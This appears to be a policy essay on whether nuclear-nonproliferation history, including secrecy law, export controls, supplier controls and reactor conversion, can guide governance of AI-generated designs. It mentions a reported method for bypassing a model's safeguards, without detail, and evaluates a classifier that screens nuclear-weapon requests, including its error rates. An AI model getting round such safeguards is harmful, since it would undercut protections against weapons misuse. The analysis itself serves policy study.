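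Under US law, "restricted data" covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the information. A design with a benign purpose can therefore be classified from the moment it is created. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a laser enrichment method that an Australian company was developing to make reactor fuel. An AI-generated design for a cheaper enrichment process might fall under the same law, but a design for a filter circuit or a wind turbine would not.

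The main test of the doctrine came in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer with little scientific training, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger came from combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together before.

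Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March 1979 while the case continued. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could lead to nuclear annihilation, a worse outcome than the damage to free speech from wrongly blocking it. The magazine appealed, but in September, before the court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

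Secrecy delayed the article by about seven months. The government could stop one magazine, but other people could still reach the same conclusions from the same public sources, and the attention surrounding the case encouraged them to try. No higher court decided whether the doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech.

Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton University, argue that the Atomic Energy Act could cover AI. A model that combined public sources into instructions for a nuclear weapon would do much what Morland did. They say that a company running a model on its own servers can filter its answers, so perhaps only the dangerous answers would be secret. If anyone can download the model's weights, the company can't reliably filter what it produces, so the weights themselves might be born secret if they contained retrievable weapons information.

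Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would find a violation if a model disclosed such information. That seems too confident, because it rests largely on one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which doesn't bind other courts, in a case that the government abandoned. In addition, the Act punishes people for communicating restricted data only if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Someone who shares an apparently harmless design would normally have no such reason.

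Judge Warren's reasoning weakens that defense. According to Zhang and Henderson, he took the magazine's "reason to believe" for granted once he was satisfied that the article could do harm. They add that AI companies have warned publicly about nuclear and other weapons risks, so prosecutors could argue that the companies knew of them. If courts accepted this argument, a company that tested its models carefully and published the results might face more legal risk than one that did no testing.

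Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers when a model would raise questions of nuclear secrecy and how to test for it. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach in the long run. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to focus on later steps, such as obtaining materials.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

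The American dispute over 3D-printed guns shows how hard it can be for a government to control a design that is already online. In May 2013, a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for a mostly plastic pistol. Officials easily recognized the danger because the design was for a weapon. A few days later, the State Department ordered the group to remove the files, saying that posting them where foreigners could download them was an unlicensed export. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times and copied them to other websites.

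Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its right to free speech. In 2016, a federal appeals court declined to lift the restrictions while the case continued. The majority reasoned that the group could publish its files later if it won, but any more files it posted in the meantime would never go away, even if it lost. They did not decide the free speech question.

In 2018 the State Department changed its position and settled with Defense Distributed, agreeing to let the group publish. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release on July 31. By then, thousands of people had downloaded files the group had put online a few days earlier. The government then moved most such files from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. The Commerce Department's exemption for published information would have freed the files from control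 altogether, so the government wrote an exception to that exemption. After more litigation, an appeals court allowed the move to take effect in 2021.

The exception, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, keeps export controls on firearm files on the internet that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. So the law can control a published design if the government writes a specific rule. This rule covers only files that a machine can use to make a complete firearm or its frame or receiver, not all writing about making guns. The government could write it because everyone already knew what the files were for.

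The rule also couldn't stop people outside the United States from designing guns. In 2020 a designer in Germany released plans for a more capable weapon, and resistance fighters in Myanmar later built copies. The controls may still have kept some files off mainstream websites and deterred casual users, but nobody has measured how many fewer guns people printed as a result. The risk added by printed guns probably varies by country, since they make much less difference where shops sell better ones.

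### Did supplier controls slow nuclear weapons programs?

Controls on nuclear goods have a longer record. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps one list of items made specifically for nuclear use and another of dual-use items. It added the dual-use list in 1992, after inspectors found how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its weapons program.

*Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten weapons programs and found that the effect of export controls and safeguards depended heavily on each country's foreign relations and circumstances. It examined why states chose uranium or plutonium for their first weapons, not how long the work took, so it is only indirect evidence about delay. Still, it suggests that a country with a willing foreign partner could often avoid controls that would have stopped a more isolated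 one.

Refusing to supply a country can also encourage it to make the goods itself. After India's 1974 test, Canada stopped supporting Pakistan's first power reactor because Pakistan would not accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. Pakistan then built a plant to make its own reactor fuel, and Grape and colleagues describe a wider decision to become self-sufficient. Canada also withdrew from India, where engineers had to finish a half-built power reactor themselves. It started up years late, but India ended up with engineers who could build reactors without foreign help.

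Export controls sometimes exposed a secret buyer even when they failed to stop the purchases. In 1978 a member of the British Parliament asked why a factory was selling specialized electrical equipment to Pakistan. Britain tightened its rules, but the buyers had already received a first shipment and looked for more in other countries. The question still helped alert Western governments to Pakistan's secret enrichment program.

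A program that makes many purchases is likely to be exposed. Suppose each purchase has a 10 percent chance of alerting somebody, independently of the others. A program that makes 20 purchases then has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of alerting somebody. A program that downloads a public file along with thousands of other people may have almost no chance of doing so.

Goods can also be intercepted in transit, unlike a file that is already public. In October 2003, American and allied officials diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The interception depended more on spies inside the Khan network than on export licensing. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later, but it had already begun secret talks about doing so before the ship was diverted.

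The evidence on Iran is also mixed. A panel of experts reported to the United Nations in 2012 that sanctions were slowing Iran's purchases of some critical items, but that enrichment continued. Iran's uranium plant is a better guide to what happens with designs. American pressure ended China's help with the plant, but Iran already had the Chinese plans and used them to build it.

Supplier controls work only if the important suppliers join in. Varnum noted that the American share of the nuclear market had fallen so far that stricter American conditions might send customers elsewhere. But the United States could use nuclear cooperation to improve another country's controls. Turkey wanted a nuclear agreement at a time when its export controls had a poor reputation and Turkish citizens were involved in the Khan network. The agreement took effect only in 2008, after Turkey had adopted its own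 catch-all rules.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the average delay. Weapons projects began to fail more often around the time suppliers tightened their rules, but Hymans mainly blames bad management, and Kemp thinks the controls now matter only for a small group of countries. Comparing known weapons programs can't settle the question, because the comparison would leave out any government that expected to fail and so never started one.

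The cases do show why controls on goods could still matter after a design becomes public. Somebody who downloads the plans has to build the machine, and if that takes a rare component or material, a supplier can refuse to sell it. A design that uses only ordinary parts would remove that protection. AI systems are useful for finding substitutes, so controls on goods may protect less well against AI-generated designs than they did against copies of Urenco's centrifuge.

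### The rules for AI in late 2026

American export controls on AI focus on computer chips, which are physical goods that only a few companies can make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to export the most advanced chips to China. In January 2026 it set conditions under which it would consider approving some of these exports, including independent testing in the United States and adequate security by the recipient (BIS, 2026).

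Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often use chips that it could not import by renting time on them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A rule that took effect on November 19 narrows this gap. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is roughly the combined power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

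The same rule removed the only export classification written specifically for model weights. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that it applied only to closed weights, which the developer keeps private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rule. Since the formal repeal, BIS has had no standing license requirement specifically for model weights, although its catch-all rules and individual letters can still cover them.

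BIS defines controlled technology by its content and has no separate rule for AI output, so an AI-generated design needs a license whenever a human engineer's would. The company that runs the AI could also be responsible. Wiley Rein explains that BIS has not treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export, provided they can't download the software and don't receive controlled technology. That position might not cover a company whose model gave a foreign user an unpublished controlled design. A company that answers millions of questions a day would struggle to check every answer against a control list.

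The US government has also restricted access to AI models directly. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone.

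The letter gave no detailed reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials seemed to be worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the bypass used to find a few minor software flaws, and argued that other public models could find the same ones. The concern was therefore computer security rather than engineering designs, but the legal method could apply to any model that gives users sensitive technical help.

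Two weeks later, Commerce allowed some organizations to use Mythos again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress had asked whether the letter relied on a catch-all rule about foreign military intelligence, what evidence it was based on, and whether other models had the same abilities.

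Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that letters of this kind don't need the review by other departments that license applications usually get, according to S&P Global (2026). He also pointed to a June executive order that lets developers voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing of models, but Kessler said companies now knew that BIS could restrict those that did not take part.

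The government could cut off Fable within hours because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. It could not have done this with a model whose weights people had already downloaded. While Fable was off, its users still had the designs they had saved.

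## How far does the nuclear evidence apply to AI designs?

Civilian nuclear assistance usually passed from one government to another, and it often included equipment, training and conditions. An AI-generated design is a file that its owner can post publicly. People who apply the nuclear evidence to one will probably overestimate how much it helps each recipient. They will also underestimate how hard it is to restrain a recipient who decides to misuse it.

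| Feature | Civilian nuclear assistance | Published AI design | Estimate of risk based on the nuclear record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Lack of fissile material stops most builders | Varies, and many designs need none | Too low if the harmful use needs only ordinary materials |
| Recipients | States | Mostly individuals and companies | Too high for each recipient |
| Choice of recipients | The supplier decides | Nobody decides | Too high for the average recipient, too low for the number of dangerous ones |
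| Contents | People, equipment and documents | A file | Too high |
| Later dependence | Fuel, parts and repairs | None | Too low |
| Range of technologies | One | Many | Too high for a typical design, unreliable for a rare dangerous one |

### What each recipient gains

Much of what is reassuring in the nuclear record comes from the difficulty of producing fissile material. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no such ingredient for governments to withhold. They are writing about AI systems, for which the nearest equivalent is advanced computer chips. How far the nuclear record applies to a design depends on what someone would have to build to misuse it. If the harmful use needs fissile material, the record applies directly. If it needs only steel and common electronics, more people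 could succeed than the record suggests, though the resulting weapon would probably do far less damage than a nuclear bomb.

States are also much more capable than most people who would download a design. A government can hire thousands of specialists and pay them for a decade, yet many nuclear weapons projects have failed. A private person with the same plans would have a much smaller chance of success.

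Kroenig found that nuclear suppliers favored countries that shared an enemy with them, and such countries had their own reasons to want a bomb. Most people who download plans for a workshop machine have no comparable motive, so the average downloader is less dangerous than the average recipient in Kroenig's data. But suppliers could also refuse to help, as several did with Egypt, while a public design is available even to someone every supplier would have refused.

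The kind of help also matters. India got a reactor, heavy water and training along with its documents, while the owner of an AI-generated design usually shares only the documents. The best nuclear comparison is therefore with programs that worked from someone else's plans, where the savings were often modest. An AI system that answers the builder's questions could provide some of the missing help, at least for problems the builder can describe or photograph.

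Finally, nuclear technology is a single field, and experts have long agreed that enrichment and reprocessing are its most dangerous parts. AI systems design everything from filter circuits to wind turbine foundations, and most of these designs are much further from a weapon than a reactor is. But no one has identified the most dangerous parts of every other field, so a dangerous design could attract little notice. The history of one technology also can't show how much the risk varies between technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that researchers have warned about relying on a single case.

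### Help without a continuing relationship

The restraints that Miller credits with keeping energy programs peaceful, detection and the threat of sanctions, depended on decades of trade with foreign suppliers.

Suppliers also used nuclear trade to bring in inspectors. According to the online appendix of an article by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, the founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to export civilian nuclear technology only if the buyer accepted international safeguards. Those inspections rely heavily on measuring nuclear material. In 1965, American officials considering how the IAEA could check a future centrifuge plant proposed measuring the uranium that entered and left it. Inspectors can't track a design this way, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

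The technical benefit of the help, by contrast, doesn't require a continuing relationship. Plans that save a builder two years of work do so even if the builder never speaks to the designer. A published design can therefore make a weapon easier to build without creating the dependence that discouraged governments from building one.

This could make a file more dangerous than a larger package of help. In the earlier invented example, a government that valued a bomb at $5 billion didn't build one even with a civilian nuclear industry, because the industry cut the construction cost but also raised the expected sanctions.

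Now suppose the government has no nuclear industry but downloads plans that cut its construction cost by $1.5 billion, from the original $6 billion to $4.5 billion. It doesn't depend on a supplier, so the expected cost of sanctions stays at the original $0.4 billion. The total falls to $4.9 billion and the government builds the bomb, even though the plans saved it less than the industry would have.

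| Starting point | Construction | Expected sanctions | Total | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.0 billion | $0.4 billion | $6.4 billion | No |
| Civilian nuclear industry | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $6.0 billion | No |
| Downloaded plans | $4.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $4.9 billion | Yes |

However, the plans change the decision only if they save more than $1.4 billion, or 70 percent of what an entire nuclear industry saves. Few files would save that much. Dennis judged that even a proven bomb design hardly sped up Pakistan's program. Plans for a much easier way to produce fissile material might save enough, because producing it is the most expensive step.

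A government that works from an AI-generated design still faces some restraints. It has to build a plant, which satellites or spies might find, and buy equipment, which might alert a seller. The United States can also threaten a country's access to banks and markets, whether or not that country buys nuclear fuel. But supplier countries lose the early warning and influence that came with supplying the technology. Trade sanctions do little to deter a private builder, so restraint would depend mostly on the police and on sellers who notice something odd.

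The closest nuclear parallels are transfers that left the original owner with no influence. Urenco had nothing to withdraw from Pakistan after Khan took its centrifuge designs, and China withdrew from Iran's uranium plant too late to recover the plans. Pakistan built a bomb, and Iran acquired a latent capability. Libya bought designs and parts from Khan's network but got almost nothing it could use. All three governments had sought the technology, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if a design reached people who weren't looking for a weapon.

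### When a file has millions of recipients

Small effects on many recipients can add up to a large one. Let *N* be the number of recipients and *p* the chance that any one of them would complete some harmful project without the help. If the help raises that chance by a proportion *r*, the expected number of extra projects is *N* × *p* × *r*. The chances in this table are invented.

| Recipients | Chance without the help | Relative increase | Expected extra projects |
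|---|---|---|---|
| 12 states | 1 in 100 | 700% | 0.84 |
| 1,000 people | 1 in a million | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 1 million people | 1 in a million | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 million people | 1 in a million | 10% | 10 |

Each person in this example starts out ten thousand times less likely to succeed than each state, and the relative increase in their chance of success is only one-seventieth as large. The file still leads to more extra projects than the help to states does if more than 8.4 million people receive it.

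The table counts projects, not deaths, and one state with a nuclear weapon could do more damage than all ten extra projects in the last row. The number of extra projects depends on the starting chance. If that chance were one in a billion instead of one in a million, 100 million recipients would produce only 0.01 extra projects.

Risk may not keep rising in proportion to the number of downloads. People who want to do harm have a reason to search for useful designs, so they might be among the first to find one. After that, another million casual readers would add little risk.

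The nuclear studies can't provide measured chances to replace the invented ones. In Miller's data, countries without an energy program started pursuing nuclear weapons at a rate of about 0.2 percent a year. That rate can't be applied to individuals, because a million people would then start 2,000 nuclear weapons programs every year. It describes governments, which have armies, taxes and hostile neighbors, and it already includes the effect of treaties and sanctions.

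The relative effect doesn't carry over from states to individuals either. Kroenig's eightfold estimate for sensitive assistance comes from states, many of which could already do much of the remaining work. A person with no hope of getting fissile material would still have almost no chance of success after an eightfold increase. But a design that removed a person's only real obstacle could raise their chance of success far more than eightfold.

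No private group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon, so there are no successes to calculate a rate for individuals from. Attacks such as Breivik's bombing are more relevant, but they involved different weapons, and failed or abandoned attempts are hard to count.

### Three kinds of design

The chance that anyone would notice misuse depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe asked why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies by treaty but not others. They compared 24 technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases.

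Each case received two scores, one for distinguishability and one for integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions develop along the same path, where people deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to increase as the technology gets cheaper.

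If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need a closer look to catch treaty violations. If the technology is also widespread, that closer look may expose unrelated military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. Five of their cases are in it, including drones since 2006 and cyber weapons. Of the five, only biotechnology has an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance.

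Nuclear technology presents only one of these problems. An enrichment plant for reactor fuel looks much like one for bombs, but enrichment has few uses and its plants are largely separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors who visit one learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal nuclear trade secrets, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that these officials feared for military secrets outside the nuclear program. The officials also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

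The framework is about treaties between states, but it can also help to sort designs by how easily others could detect misuse.

| Design | Is military use easy to tell from civilian use? | Is the technology common in the economy? | Chance of detecting misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant for reactor fuel | No | No | Reasonable, if inspectors have access |
| Large rocket for launching satellites | Yes once deployed, less so on paper | No | Good, because other states can watch the launch sites |
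| Ordinary engine or machine tool | No | Yes | Poor |

A design can be harder to judge than the finished object, as with rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space program, and the United States would not agree to a missile freeze without inspections. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the larger space rockets stood on well-known launch pads, so American officials could tell them apart and stopped asking for inspections. A design file has no launch site, so one of the best clues is missing until somebody builds the rocket.

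Ordinary machinery is the closest comparison for most of what AI systems now design. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate industrial manufacturing, 3D printing, semiconductors and internal combustion engines as widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. After the First World War, the victorious powers tried to stop Germany from making arms in about 7,000 factories. Many of their machines could make either weapons or civilian goods, and one firm produced artillery while claiming to work on railway equipment. Inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits, which Germany accepted only because it had lost the war.

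The nuclear record is too reassuring about detection for designs of this kind. But being in the dead zone doesn't show how dangerous a design is. Motor vehicles are in it too, and a new engine design may add very little risk if builders can already choose from hundreds of others.

The scores also leave some important differences unexplained. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings: military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, armed forces make little use of the technology, and industry uses it widely. Yet the chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological weapons treaty does not. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals outside it, so the two dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

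Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone as well. They suggest that states focus on how others use the technology instead of trying to limit who has it, which they admit means responding only after the damage is done. That drawback is especially serious for a published design, because no one can take it back.

### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Most of the wider argument about AI and nuclear technology concerns how to govern AI systems, not what people might build from the designs those systems generate. Political leaders and AI executives have often made the comparison. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an equivalent of the American agency that regulates nuclear plants.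 Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a commission advising Congress has recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI.

Horowitz and Kahn think comparing AI to nuclear technology misleads policymakers, partly because AI lacks a scarce ingredient. AI also has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology, in their view, is a weapon. They also argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI gradually becomes more valuable as it improves. They would rather govern AI through standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel.

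The contrast between all-or-nothing weapons and gradual AI is less convincing for latent capability. A finished bomb may change a country's position at once, but the ability to build one grows gradually as the country trains engineers and builds reactors and enrichment plants. Nuclear latency is therefore a better comparison for AI-generated designs than nuclear weapons are.

In the same AI Frontiers article, Horowitz and Kahn say it is uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people the knowledge to make weapons of mass destruction. They add that more physics doctorates could also help countries get such weapons, yet governments don't regulate degrees as they do weapons. This has become less uncertain since they wrote in June 2025, at least in biology, where Anthropic now treats some of its models as able to give meaningful help with known weapons. Their point about degrees still matters, because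 a design can make a weapon somewhat easier to build without being worth restricting.

Gibbons stresses that AI causes harm indirectly, when individuals misuse models that companies have released, and cites two experts who see no nuclear counterpart to such a release. But publishing a design does have a partial nuclear counterpart. The United States published reprocessing methods that Indian engineers later used, and Iraqi scientists drew on declassified American research. Unlike these published materials, an AI model can answer a reader's questions and produce new designs.

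Hatz, however, argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even though the two differ. Nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, examples of what failed, and precedents for ambitious proposals. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", borrows from Atoms for Peace. Participating countries would regulate the most advanced AI, share its benefits, and withhold essential inputs from countries that stayed out. Hatz also argues that researchers can learn from finding that a successful nuclear policy is unsuitable for AI.

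That is a fair defense of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't justify using that history to predict how often people will misuse AI designs. Such a prediction is sound only if the causes are similar in both cases, and several of the most important causes differ.

Some supporters of the nuclear analogy claim only that the methods of arms control carry over to AI. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses arms control to examine how the United States and China might monitor each other's large AI training runs, and calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic." Nuclear negotiators learned a great deal about the trade-off between checking compliance and exposing secrets, and that knowledge could be useful even if countries have different reasons for competing over AI. Daley's proposal relies on data centers being large and visible, so it would do little about a design, which anyone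 can store on an ordinary laptop.

The nuclear comparison may also suit some kinds of AI better than others. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style governance might work for dangerous AI that requires substantial resources and has physical parts that governments can monitor. For dangerous AI that is easy to get, Vermeer considers genetic engineering a better model. A hazardous design on a public website would be closer to genetic engineering, since people could copy it without a large facility. But the genetic engineering model offers less protection than the nuclear one, because biology has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspections.

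## What can be done before a design is shared?

Before sharing a design, its owner can look for harmful uses, change the design, or choose who gets it. Once the design is public, nobody can recall it, and export controls mostly stop applying.

### Making the design harder to misuse

Nuclear engineers have spent almost fifty years converting research reactors to fuel that is harder to use in a bomb. These small reactors produce neutrons for science, medicine and industry rather than generating electricity. Most of those built before the late 1970s ran on highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, the readily fissile form. Some used uranium enriched above 90 percent, which is suitable for weapons. In 1978 the United States began a program to convert the reactors to low-enriched fuel, which nobody could use in a bomb without enriching it further.

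Conversion to low-enriched fuel would have hindered Iraq's crash effort of 1990, which relied on the highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel. Iraq would then have needed a working enrichment plant, which it didn't have. But conversion would have made no difference to India's Canadian reactor, which ran on natural uranium and was dangerous because of the plutonium it made.

By September 2025, the program had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 research reactors and isotope plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. One of the latest was a training reactor at Kyoto University. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons and works against their spread, reports in *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership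 with Japan* (2025) that the work took a decade, partly because two of the reactor's cores needed a new kind of fuel.

The total of 111 overstates what the program achieved. Between 2009 and 2014 it counted 9 conversions and 17 shutdowns, but very few shutdowns resulted from efforts to reduce highly enriched uranium, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). Most of those reactors were obsolete, no longer needed or too expensive to run. The program also counted a reactor as converted once it held a single low-enriched fuel assembly. The University of Michigan's reactor was counted as converted from 1981, but its spent highly enriched fuel stayed on site until 1987.

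The work is also taking far longer than planned. In 2009 the program expected to finish by 2018, but by 2016 the target was 2035. Around 2014 it had dealt with 88 of the 200 reactors on its list, and it has since dealt with only about two more a year. If the list hasn't changed, finishing by 2035 would require about nine a year.

Most of the easy conversions came first. The remaining high-performance reactors need fuel that packs much more uranium into the same space, and early versions failed in testing. The National Academies also found that the fuel's developers had not involved its manufacturers early enough. The operators of Belgium's BR2 reactor, which produces about a quarter of the world's supply of a widely used medical isotope, hope for approval to convert in 2027 after ten years of work (Hale, *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel*, 2026). Germany's FRM II still runs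 on highly enriched fuel, and a test of the replacement fuel is due in 2028 (World Nuclear News, *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion*, 2026). Other obstacles are political. In 2016 Russia had more than 40 percent of the remaining reactors, and its government did not consider converting them a priority.

Congress provided $143.2 million for reactor conversion and uranium supply in the 2026 budget year, and the Department of Energy asked for $117.8 million for 2027. Both figures include work on fuel for new power reactors, so they overstate the cost of conversion, but they leave out spending by other governments and by reactor operators. Operators worry about the price of the new fuel. If a few large users don't convert, the others will have to share the fixed costs of making the fuel.

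Conversion affects only a small part of the world's highly enriched uranium. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates the total at about 1,240 tonnes, of which about 1,100 is in weapons or available for them. Countries without nuclear weapons have about 4 tonnes. Reducing that amount makes sense because it is enough for more than a hundred bombs, but conversion does little about countries that already have a weapons program.

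Much of the expense came from changing reactors already built around the more dangerous fuel. The Energy Department now also works with designers of new reactors to make the reactors harder to misuse. An AI-generated design is at an even earlier stage. It is still a file, so changing it costs little, and an AI system could suggest several versions that do the same job.

A partial change may also be possible much sooner than a complete one. The National Academies estimated that all but one of the high-performance reactors in the United States and Europe could probably use an existing type of fuel at 45 percent enrichment or less, with little effect on their work. They urged the United States to make this switch while it developed a better fuel.

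However, anyone who downloads a design can edit it. Suppose the engineer changes the key-copying machine so that it can cut only the key to the building's front door. If only a metal stop prevents it from cutting apartment keys, a burglar can leave the stop out. The change would protect the neighbors much better if restoring the missing ability took as much skill as designing a new machine. Reactor conversion had a further advantage, because a reactor's owner usually can't make highly enriched fuel and has to ask a supplier for it.

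### Looking for harmful uses

In Wentworth's hypothetical, the owner never asks whether the fusion generator could be turned into a bomb. An AI company could have its system check every design for that risk, or the owner could send the plans to independent reviewers.

Confirming a danger is much easier than ruling one out. If an AI system reports that a design could become a weapon and explains how, an expert can check that one route. To verify a report of no harmful use, the expert would have to consider every route, including some that nobody has thought of. The user is even less able to judge the answer, because someone with the expertise to do so might not have needed an AI to design the machine.

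Cryptographers have a similar problem with AI-generated results. A July 2026 blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results*, explains that a complete attack on a cryptographic scheme is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. It is harder to check a claim that an attack is somewhat faster than earlier ones. A computer can check a formal proof, but an expert may still have to decide whether it proves the right statement. A proof that a machine is safe would have the same weakness, since somebody would first have to define every kind of harm the proof had to rule out.

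A reviewer might miss a harmful use in another field, or one that becomes practical only when someone combines two published designs. Adding reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers has a 70 percent chance of spotting a harmful use, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 2.7 percent of the time. Three copies of the same AI model might all overlook the same thing, so the chance that all three miss it could stay close to 30 percent.

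Even experienced technical programs can choose reviewers who are too close to a design's developers. The National Academies found that the experts who reviewed the new reactor fuel were technically strong but had close ties to its developers, and recommended bringing in outsiders. Those experts were looking for engineering problems, but reviewers looking for misuse could also share a designer's assumptions.

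### Screening for nuclear risks

AI developers already screen for nuclear risks, but mostly by looking at what users ask. Anthropic began working with NNSA in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year testing its Claude models in a secure environment. NNSA then gave the company a list of warning signs that separate questions about developing weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories.

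Privacy rules and government secrecy kept the two sides from exchanging data, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations. Anthropic's *nuclear safeguards for ai* reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent correctly overall.

These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test conversations were harmful, far more than in real use. The test used somewhat more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 percent of harmless conversations would still flag none of those 80 about one time in twenty.

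Even at a much lower error rate, most flags would be false alarms because real attempts are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million conversations about nuclear topics come from people seeking help with a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct.

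On real conversations, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who were sending harmful requests without knowing it was there. Catching them is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many real attempts the classifier missed.

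Private companies have trouble testing for nuclear risks on their own. OpenAI concluded in 2024 that its o1 model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but noted that the company couldn't assess some of the steps because it had no access to classified information. The National Nuclear Security Administration's budget for 2027 includes money for experts who have this access and can evaluate AI models.

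*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, adds that it is often hard to tell whether a piece of nuclear knowledge is harmful on its own. Its experts consider access to nuclear material the main obstacle for an attacker, and suggest that strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than testing AI models.

Anthropic's classifier would probably do little about the danger in Wentworth's story. It is meant to allow ordinary questions about nuclear energy, and a request for a garage fusion generator looks like one. Catching the danger would require someone to examine the finished design as well as the conversation.

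### Sharing in stages, or not at all

An owner who isn't sure a design is safe can start by sharing it with only a few people. The fewer people who have the plans, the more the owner can do if someone later discovers a danger.

| Who has the design | What the owner can do about a newly discovered danger | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers only | Change or abandon the design | Nobody benefits yet |
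| A few known builders | Warn them privately and send a corrected version | Others have to wait or go without |
| One manufacturer, which sells finished machines | Stop sales and recall machines | Buyers pay more, and some may copy the machine anyway |
| Everyone | Warn the public, including possible attackers | The release is permanent |

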